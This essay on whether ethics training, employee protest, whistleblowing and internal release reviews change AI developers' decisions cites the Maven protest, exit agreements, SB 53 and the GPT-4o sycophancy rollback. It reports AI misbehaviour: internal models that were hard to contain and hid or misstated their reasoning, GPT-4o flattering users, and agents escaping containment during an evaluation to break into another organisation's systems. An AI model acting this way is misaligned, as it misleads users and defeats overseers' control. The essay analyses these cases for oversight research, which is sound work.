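The banker's case also differs from most AI cases because an adviser decides for herself what to recommend, whereas an engineer who finds a dangerous capability usually has to persuade somebody else. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily name risks and the safeguards they wanted, but felt unable to introduce them. They described deadlines, box-ticking compliance, rewards for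 speed, and professional repercussions for people who raised concerns.

The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and lead author Alessia Vlasceanu concludes that more intensive training for engineers won't make the difference. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* similarly argues that AI researchers whose work ends up in military and surveillance systems often have no institutional means of influencing how others use it, however carefully they reflect.

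Volkswagen fits this account. McNamara and colleagues recount that its engineers complained to management about the emissions software but did not go to the authorities, and the company sold the cars. More ethics teaching would have done little to help people who already knew something was wrong, unless it had taught them where else to complain.

Still, interviews like these can't settle whether training is useless, because an engineer who has never learned to recognise a risk won't complain of being unable to act on it. The Manchester team plans a larger survey, which should at least show how common the problem is.

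Some of the lack of agency may also come from a mistaken belief that others don't care. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, 22% of final-year students and recent graduates were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% thought this was the typical view in their field. A course could correct that impression in an afternoon by polling its students. People who know that their colleagues share a worry may find it easier to raise, or to join a public pledge or protest, though the survey didn't test this.

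### Training as a supply of people

The best reply to the Manchester researchers is that training can matter even if it doesn't change how anyone behaves in their current job. Review boards, safety teams and government testing bodies need staff, and those people have to learn the work somewhere. On this view, a funder should judge a course by where its graduates work five years later and what decisions they can make there.

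The reply depends on there being jobs to fill. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked what she calls the responsible tech workforce. Roles focused on ethical technology, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of its jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles in compliance and regulation grew rapidly. Part of the fall in share reflects growth in other roles, and the figures don't isolate safety teams at frontier developers. But they suggest that anyone training people for this field should check what employers are hiring for. Being able to run dangerous-capability tests, as well as explain why they matter, may improve a graduate's job prospects.

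Safety fellowships take this approach furthest. Programmes such as MATS support people through some months of AI safety research under an experienced mentor, and many fellows hope to join a safety team afterwards. Funders will ask how many do, but that number is easy to misread because fellowships select people who are already talented and keen.

Suppose that 70 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later. If 50 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place also do, the fellowship has added only about 20 people to the field. Its effect on safety practice could be smaller still. If a developer can fund ten safety researchers and hires a fellow as one of them, the team still has ten, and it gains only the difference in ability between the fellow and the person it would otherwise have hired. The fellowship adds more where teams have posts they cannot fill.

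A programme with more good applicants than places could use a lottery to choose among those it cannot rank on merit, then follow both those admitted and those turned away. It should record each person's employer and what they have the power to do, since a job on a safety team may give them no say over releases.

The experiments offer modest hope that training can change what existing staff individually control, such as how carefully a tester looks for a danger or how frankly she reports what she found. A course is most likely to help if she practises on real cases and is reminded of the training when the report is due. Training will change launch dates and decisions to withhold a model only if the people trained are the ones who make those decisions. When training fails, the company may still record full attendance and high quiz scores. The failure is visible in the launch records, which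 show that testers have no more time than before and that the safeguards staff asked for are still missing.

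## Protest, refusal and warning by employees

Engineers who can't delay a launch themselves can still put pressure on the executives who can by refusing the work, resigning, or telling outsiders what they know. A refusal or resignation deprives the company of time and skill, while a warning may drive away customers or attract a regulator's attention. Executives who expect to lose more by going ahead than by giving way have a business reason to give way, even if they think the staff are wrong.

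Frontier developers are unusually exposed to pressure from employees because few people can do their most valuable work. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI recalls a technologist estimating that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Google once paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

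### What gives staff leverage

A few employees who are hard to replace can have more influence than many who are not. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes his attempt to stop the company from signing a military contract. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten people it could hardly replace might change its mind. He also thought management could easily break up a large group by offering a few senior members $15 million each to stay. The others would then no longer know who was still committed, and most would probably stay too.

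Having many employees involved helps when they commit themselves publicly and together, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when they threatened to leave unless their dismissed chief executive returned. Their demand was also specific, so anyone could see whether the board had met it. If staff ask only for more attention to ethics, management can meet the request by issuing a memo and changing nothing else.

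Publicity alerts customers, journalists and colleagues to the problem. It also makes legal protection more important, because people who speak out may lose their jobs or shares. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report law-breaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

### Google and the Pentagon

In late 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to label objects in drone footage. The press revealed the contract in March 2018, and several employees resigned. Castelino reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) that about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology". On 1 June Google told staff that it would let the contract expire the following March, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not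 promised to refuse other military AI work.

There is good evidence that the protest caused this decision. The Intercept (2019) recounts that Google had described Maven to staff as "only" a $9 million project, but leaks showed that executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year. So within three months of the protest starting, the company gave up something it wanted. The protest had less effect on the Pentagon, because another company took over the work and ran some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

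The protest also produced a written policy. While employees were protesting against Maven, management told them that it would write principles for defence work, according to a New York Times report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*. Google published the principles that June, promising not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Turner credits the principles with Google's decision later that year to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

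Google removed both promises in February 2025, less than seven years after its staff had won them in writing. In the new text, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025).

Google's internal ethics reviews, which it set up after Maven, may have outlasted the promise they were meant to enforce. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, and Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Nothing public connects this decision to staff pressure.

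The biggest test came the same month, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful purpose" as the only limit on its use of their models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a similar deal. Dean and other Google researchers then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

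This seems to have had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March in which unnamed sources said that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered that it had dropped Maven after a protest eight years earlier, and the brief made them worry that it might back out again.

Google signed anyway in April. The Next Web quotes contract language that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts say the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits, and one adds that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

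| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified AI deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600 before the deal, about 1,000 a week later |
| Demand | Cancel the contract and renounce warfare technology | Refuse classified AI contracts |
| Rivals | Other technology giants had wanted the work | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
| Risk in refusing | Loss of present and future contracts | The same, plus possible treatment like Anthropic's |
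| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed |

Staff were also in a weaker position by 2026. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Because there were so many differences between the two years, nobody can say which difference decided the outcome.

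Turner also made a specific demand, in a 25-page counterproposal that included contract terms and a review body. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment of it. A detailed proposal is useful to an executive who is already willing to fight for it, but Turner never found such an executive.

OpenAI's staff may have had slightly more success. The company's own Pentagon deal led to employee dissent, at least one senior resignation and customer boycotts of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Nolan's account doesn't separate the influence of employees from that of customers, who could hurt OpenAI's revenue directly.

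Objectors at Google have since turned to resignation and collective bargaining. A director left in June, as Collins reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Neither departure is known to have changed the contract.

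A union could make refusal less dependent on a few star employees. DeepMind's British staff began seeking one in May, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). On 12 November, two unions asked the government's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot of about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout.

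As of 1 December, organisers expected a vote on union recognition soon. They want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, as Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Winning the vote wouldn't automatically give them that right, because when British law forces an employer to recognise a union, the employer is only required to bargain over pay, hours and holidays.

### The autonomous weapons pledge

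In July 2018, a month after Google published its principles, AI researchers and companies pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which kill without a person making the final decision. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the time the pledge was announced, as Conn reported in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). The signatories included Google DeepMind as an organisation, and Hassabis, Dean and Elon Musk as individuals.

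Their later conduct gives little sign that the pledge constrained their companies. In February 2026, Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in the drone-swarm contest that Google had just left, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* contrasts the bid with Musk's signing of the pledge. A defender could reply that a person would still give these drones spoken orders, but whether that counts as making the final decision to kill depends on the design, which is secret.

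Google's case is also debatable. Turner thinks that signatories who stayed after the April deal were supporting autonomous weapons, because Google had given up its power to restrict how the Pentagon used its models. But Google didn't agree to build a weapon, and it said it did not intend its system for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The pledge had no rule for a general-purpose model that a customer might use in a forbidden way, no body to decide such cases and no penalty for getting them wrong.

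Dean did leave in August 2026, to start a company that Google will invest in, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner welcomed this as honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal. A founder who takes his former employer's money does it little harm by leaving. Anthropic, meanwhile, refused the Pentagon's terms at great expense, so a signature on the pledge was evidently a poor guide to which companies would refuse.

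### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Staff have had clearer success in changing the rules on what they may say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

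Altman said within a day that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Less than a week after the first story, OpenAI began telling former employees that it was releasing them from the promise not to criticise it. The practice had existed for years and ended within days of its exposure, so it is hard to think of a cause other than the exposure. It was also easy for OpenAI to concede, since dropping the clause delayed no product and lost it no contract.

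In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

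Companies have moved furthest on the first of these demands. In July 2024 Anthropic said that it would not enforce non-disparagement clauses in some of its past severance agreements, and later that year OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Both changes came soon after public pressure by staff and were probably connected to it, but a published policy doesn't show that a complaint has ever stopped a company from doing something. Some employees also turned to the government. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

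California then wrote part of what the letter proposed into law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law's close match with the letter doesn't prove that the signatories brought it about.

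The law also leaves large gaps. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may not be covered. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, even though the Maven protest and the end of OpenAI's exit agreements both began with press reports. A funder who wants more employees to speak up might therefore help by paying for independent lawyers who can tell them, before they talk to anyone, what the law protects.

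### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. By late 2026, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

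OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a delay in training a recent model. Six days after the report, Anthropic announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models.

There is little evidence that the staff brought about these decisions. Anthropic was already citing the training delay when Mills published, so her report can't have caused it, although earlier internal argument might have. Senior people had also been saying similar things in public. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits across the industry. Executives and worried staff may have been reacting to the same test results.

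The employees also didn't agree on what to demand. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use, but Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### Who replaces the people who leave

Resignation may be self-defeating if the company replaces whoever leaves with someone less likely to object. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would resist a dangerous launch, and ten of them resign. If the replacements are as likely to object as the original staff were, two of them will, and the company will have 12 objectors. If none of the replacements object, it will have ten. Most of the loss comes from the departures, so careful hiring can't undo much of it.

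This is a strong argument against leaving quietly. It is weaker where the people who stay have no influence. Turner believes this was true at Google, citing their failure to get even one binding term into the April contract. The Brookings essay also predicts that those who resign will be replaced, but often by people with similar ideas. Neither author has data on the replacements. Settling the matter would require comparing how teams handled difficult launches before and after their objectors left.

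People who leave can also do things that they couldn't do as employees. Kokotajlo helped expose OpenAI's exit agreements by refusing to sign his. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because of concerns about safety. Anthropic later refused terms that OpenAI accepted, but it also gave OpenAI another rival to race against. If a departing researcher joins a competitor, the departure doesn't slow the industry as a whole.

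Threatening to leave usually gives staff more influence than leaving, because executives can still keep them by changing course. Staff who want to use this leverage should do so before the company signs the contract or sets the launch date. The leverage may shrink as AI takes over more engineering work. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought automation was already making internal resistance harder.

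So far, employees have got a company to withhold its work from one customer, publish limits on its conduct and stop silencing former staff. They did best with a narrow demand that the company could meet without serious loss, and when outsiders could check whether it had done so. There is no public evidence that employees have lengthened a round of testing or stopped the release of a frontier model. When a protest fails, management may hold meetings and circulate a memo about responsibility, but the contract or launch goes ahead on the same terms and the organisers leave one at a time.

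## Internal review before release

Staff who protest against a launch have to get the attention of executives who may prefer not to listen. With an internal review, the company considers the same concerns as part of its normal procedures. One person or group gathers evidence about a product's risks, and another decides whether the company can release it. A good review could therefore address these concerns without anyone resigning or talking to a journalist. Whether it does depends mostly on details outsiders rarely see, such as when the reviewers first hear about the product.

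### How a review works

Suppose a developer wants to release a new version of its chatbot. A rule or a request triggers a review. The product team prepares the case for release, which covers test results, the red team's findings and the remaining risks. Reviewers judge the case, someone with authority makes the decision, and the company keeps a record. At each of these five steps, the company can make the review effective or reduce it to a formality.

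| Step | What gives the review force | What makes it a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every project needs a review before it gets money or computing power | The product team decides whether and when to ask for a review |
| Preparing the case | Reviewers can see the raw results and order more tests | Reviewers see only a summary that the product team wrote |
| Judging the case | The reviewers' pay and promotion don't depend on the launch | The reviewers report to the manager who set the launch date |
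| Stopping a release | Nothing ships until a named reviewer signs | The product ships on schedule unless a senior executive steps in |
| Keeping a record | The file contains each objection and the answer to it | The file contains the word "approved" |

If teams decide whether they need a review, the ones that think least about risk will probably ask least often. A rule that covers only major releases has a similar weakness, because the people who want to launch usually decide what counts as major. Reviewers also have more options when a review starts early, since they can suggest changes such as different training data while the team is still planning the model. A week before launch, they can suggest little except a delay, which is the

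option the team least wants.

The rule on who can stop a release determines who has to do the persuading. If a product can't ship without a reviewer's signature, a reviewer who is unsure can wait until the product team convinces her. If it ships by default, she has to convince an executive to stop it, perhaps with only a hunch and two days to go. But requiring a signature could let a timid reviewer hold up harmless products for months.

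A company might reasonably let its chief executive overrule the reviewers, as OpenAI does, but a written record of their objections then matters more. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of command that is pushing for release. An executive who has to sign the answer may think harder about it, and investigators can read it later if the launch goes badly.

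### Ethics staff without authority

Many reviewers have had little of this backing. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* drew on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but many interviewees said their main problem was a lack of support from senior leaders. They also repeatedly faced three more specific barriers.

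The launch schedule was one obstacle to internal review. Product managers controlled the time and money that ethics work needed, and they resisted advice that might delay a release. Teams often came to the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when changes were hardest to make.

Companies also rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged described having to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He didn't see anyone produce such evidence while he was there.

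The remaining barrier was constant reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, so reshuffles that could break those relationships were especially damaging. One interviewee rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. That sometimes worked, but it depended on who was on the team.

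Staff who pushed harder took a personal risk. One man started the AI ethics work at his company, but left because he expected to have to tell a team not to launch. He had no protection if he did, and he thought people in that position were often too junior to make such decisions. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel obliged to speak up.

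The companies had published principles and released ethics tools, but whether these affected a product depended on individuals persuading others. The researchers call this decoupling. They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of the six had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

A few interviewees described a better process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of product development and a committee had to review and approve any "sensitive" use. These interviewees mostly liked the process and thought it caught problems that others would have missed. The study didn't measure whether their products were safer. It also has a selection problem, since the researchers approached more than 150 people and many declined. Some declined because of confidentiality agreements, which may have most restricted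 the people with the worst experiences.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, looked more directly for what helps. It drew on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Responsible AI was even more of a personal project then. Of the 26, 14 worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Most organisations acted only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Some staff got around this by asking in meetings what would happen if an investigative news outlet found out.

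Interviewees had more success where the work was part of their job description, where several teams shared responsibility for reviews, and where the legal department backed them. In several cases, volunteers investigated a model that was already on its way to release, and the company created a full-time team because of what they found. Finding one serious problem may therefore build more support for reviews than a long argument about principles.

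Rakova and colleagues also recommend giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto. The idea came from a workshop where people already interested in responsible AI discussed an imaginary company, so it shows what practitioners want, but the study has no data on whether vetoes work. Still, it fits the later interviews, in which staff had very little authority over their colleagues, even though those colleagues were sympathetic.

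### Stanford's hold on research money

Stanford University has tried a review that is much harder to skip. Its Ethics and Society Review covers research proposals instead of products, and an AI institute at the university withholds grant money until the researchers complete the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe the first year in *ESR* (2021).

Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. At least two academics, usually from different fields, read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5, and a panel discusses the most worrying cases. In early rounds, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers changed the form to require applicants to describe how they would reduce each risk. Any company could easily make the same change to its own forms.

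The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported all 41.

The panel rejected none of these proposals, but some changed during review. One team wanted to develop sensors to detect stress at work, and an oppressive employer could use them for surveillance. The team's original statement promised to take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific design features. The team's reply covered data protection but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. After more discussion, the team agreed to explain its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. This commitment won't stop a determined employer, but it is more specific than the original promise, and anyone can check whether the team keeps it. An evaluator judging a review like this one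 should compare what teams submitted with what the panel approved, and give less weight to the approval rate.

The organisers also surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their research design, as did 67% of those the panel had asked for a further response. The 58% figure is uncertain because so few answered, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the review influenced none of the twelve projects that did not answer, the share would fall to about 38%.

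The results are also self-reported, which adds further doubt. "Influenced" could mean a new safeguard or a reworded paragraph, and researchers may overrate a process that their own colleagues run. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline and that a few people applied for the grants partly because of the review. But the survey left out the six large grants, which all had to go through further rounds, so it may have missed some of the biggest changes. Independent readers could resolve much of this doubt by comparing the original proposals with the research that followed.

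The review has at least continued, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which provides the grants. One team was planning software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. Examples on the form helped the team realise that someone could use the software to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The team consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily came back for more help.

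The panel never had a veto, because the funder kept the final decision. It had influence because researchers couldn't start spending until they had dealt with it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could do something similar by attaching a review to the approval of new staff. At a frontier developer, attaching it to the allocation of computing time would probably work better, since no team can train a model without computing time. The comparison is limited, though, because a university loses little if a grant starts a month late, whereas a developer may lose customers to a rival.

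### The sections that developers leave blank

Reviewers also depend on what a team documents, and developers document some things much more readily than others. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The data come from October 2022, when fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, though models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads.

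| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained the model | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers can describe a model's training from memory, but they have to run tests to fill in the evaluation section and admit weaknesses to fill in the limitations section. Popular models had these two sections filled in more often, but more than half of the top 100 still had no evaluation section.

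Writing time can't explain all of the gaps. For the study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each. Running a proper evaluation would take much longer, but describing known limitations would not.

Model-building software appears to have automatically inserted 542 of the 639 environmental sections. A company could fill in its review files the same way and reach near-perfect completion without anyone having thought about the answers. Automation is a sensible way to record a number such as energy use, but it can't replace a tester's judgement about how a model might fail.

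These figures don't describe frontier developers very well. Many of the cards came from small teams and hobbyists, and a frontier developer's internal files may be far more complete. Liang and colleagues also detected sections by searching for keywords, which shows little about the sections' quality. The pattern is still useful to a reviewer, who can refuse to consider a case until the evaluation and limitations sections are filled in.

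### The flattering GPT-4o

Even a complete review file can mislead if nobody measured the right thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's review.

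In the review, staff tested the model's skills in areas such as mathematics and coding, and experts talked to it to see whether anything seemed wrong. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. A small number of users also tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with reactions to the old one. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

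Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. Test scores were generally good and trial users liked the new version, so OpenAI launched it despite the testers' vague doubts.

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the model was misbehaving. They changed its system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now says launching it was the wrong decision.

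The favourable user trial probably deserved much less weight than it got. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial counted the same kind of ratings. A more flattering model would tend to do well in both, so flattery may explain some of the trial's favourable result.

The testers' doubts are easier to judge in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development, that testers struggle to identify what is wrong with them, and that OpenAI probably had hundreds of other signals to consider. If executives held back every update that felt off to someone, they might release very little. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. But it could have investigated these doubts without cancelling the launch.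 Staff could have asked the testers for examples, then compared how the old and new versions replied to users with bad ideas, which might have taken a few days.

OpenAI changed its launch rules within a week. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the review and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, and it concluded that no launch is "small".

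These changes look good as described. The best evidence that they work would be OpenAI holding back a later update because its testers objected, even though users liked it in trials. OpenAI was also fortunate that users noticed the flattery quickly and that it could restore the old model, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

### Adopting a checklist and using it

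Medicine has larger studies of what happens when an organisation adopts a new safety procedure. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), Haynes and colleagues studied eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. The checklist was meant to improve communication within surgical teams and make their work more consistent. Deaths fell by almost half, and thousands of hospitals took up the idea.

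Ontario then made the surgical safety checklist nearly universal. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals (2009 study) | 101 Ontario hospitals (2014 study) |
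|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a drop close to the halving of deaths reported in 2009, though a smaller benefit remains possible.

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams completed the checklist without really using it. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they were reporting on themselves. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial in which Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only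 among patients whose checklist was complete. But staff may be most likely to skip items when a patient is already in trouble, and Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection accounts for much of the difference.

Training may matter too. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some educational programme, but the province required no formal team training. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits tested the checklist together with extensive team training or a much broader set of checks. A study summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* found that surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 36.6% in relative terms after hospitals introduced the checklist within a national safety programme, but it is not known how much of that fall came from the checklist itself.

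The checklist may also be less effective than it first appeared. The 2009 study had no comparison group, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Ontario's patients faced lower risks to begin with, which left less room for improvement. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

An AI developer can learn almost nothing from a count of completed reviews. A better check would be for someone to sit in on a random sample of reviews and note whether the reviewers asked questions and whether anyone changed the product as a result.

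### Normalisation of deviance

A review that works well in its first year can weaken later without anyone deciding to weaken it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they come to see the departure as normal.

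Barkett and colleagues recount how this happened at NASA. Engineers had seen hot gas wear away the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets and documented the damage openly. But each shuttle came home safely, so managers took each flight as more evidence that the damage was acceptable. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but the burden of proof gradually reversed, and on the night before the last launch, those who wanted to delay it had to show that it was unsafe. They couldn't, and their managers overruled them.

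The managers were wrong to treat past successful launches as proof that the defect was harmless. Suppose a defect causes a disaster in one launch out of 50. Ten launches in a row will still go well about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), so ten successful launches are only weak evidence that the defect is harmless. People find this hard to accept, especially when a delay would be expensive.

An AI company could drift in the same way. A reviewer might learn that a model occasionally hides its reasoning, and approve it with extra monitoring. The next model does this slightly more often, and the reviewer compares it with the previous model instead of the original standard. After four or five releases, the company ships a model it would have rejected at the start.

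Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier developers face the conditions that produce this drift. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, and developers take false comfort from past releases that caused no catastrophe. Safety staff may have information that never reaches decision-makers. Developers also largely set and check their own standards, so few outsiders could notice the drift. As evidence that the danger is real, the paper cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another organisation's systems.

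Barkett and colleagues admit that resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies are consistent with companies learning to do a difficult job, as well as with drift. They propose distinguishing the two by looking at what happens before policies change. A company that is learning should change its policies after new information about safety, while one that is drifting should loosen them after rivals make a move.

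By that test, the launch rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o withdrawal look like learning. The company's provision for lowering safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model looks more like an opening for drift, though a single clause can't establish a trend. Researchers would have to classify many years of revisions to apply the test properly, and private practice might still differ from the published text.

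Barkett and colleagues want developers to require fresh evidence of safety for each new model, and to separate the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it. *Unsafe at any AUC* adds that organisations should reward their "curmudgeons", the people who habitually look for what could go wrong, and examine near misses as critically as accidents. A simpler precaution would be to keep a list of every exception reviewers have granted and to judge each new model against the original standard. The list would let a newcomer quickly see how far the company had moved from that standard.

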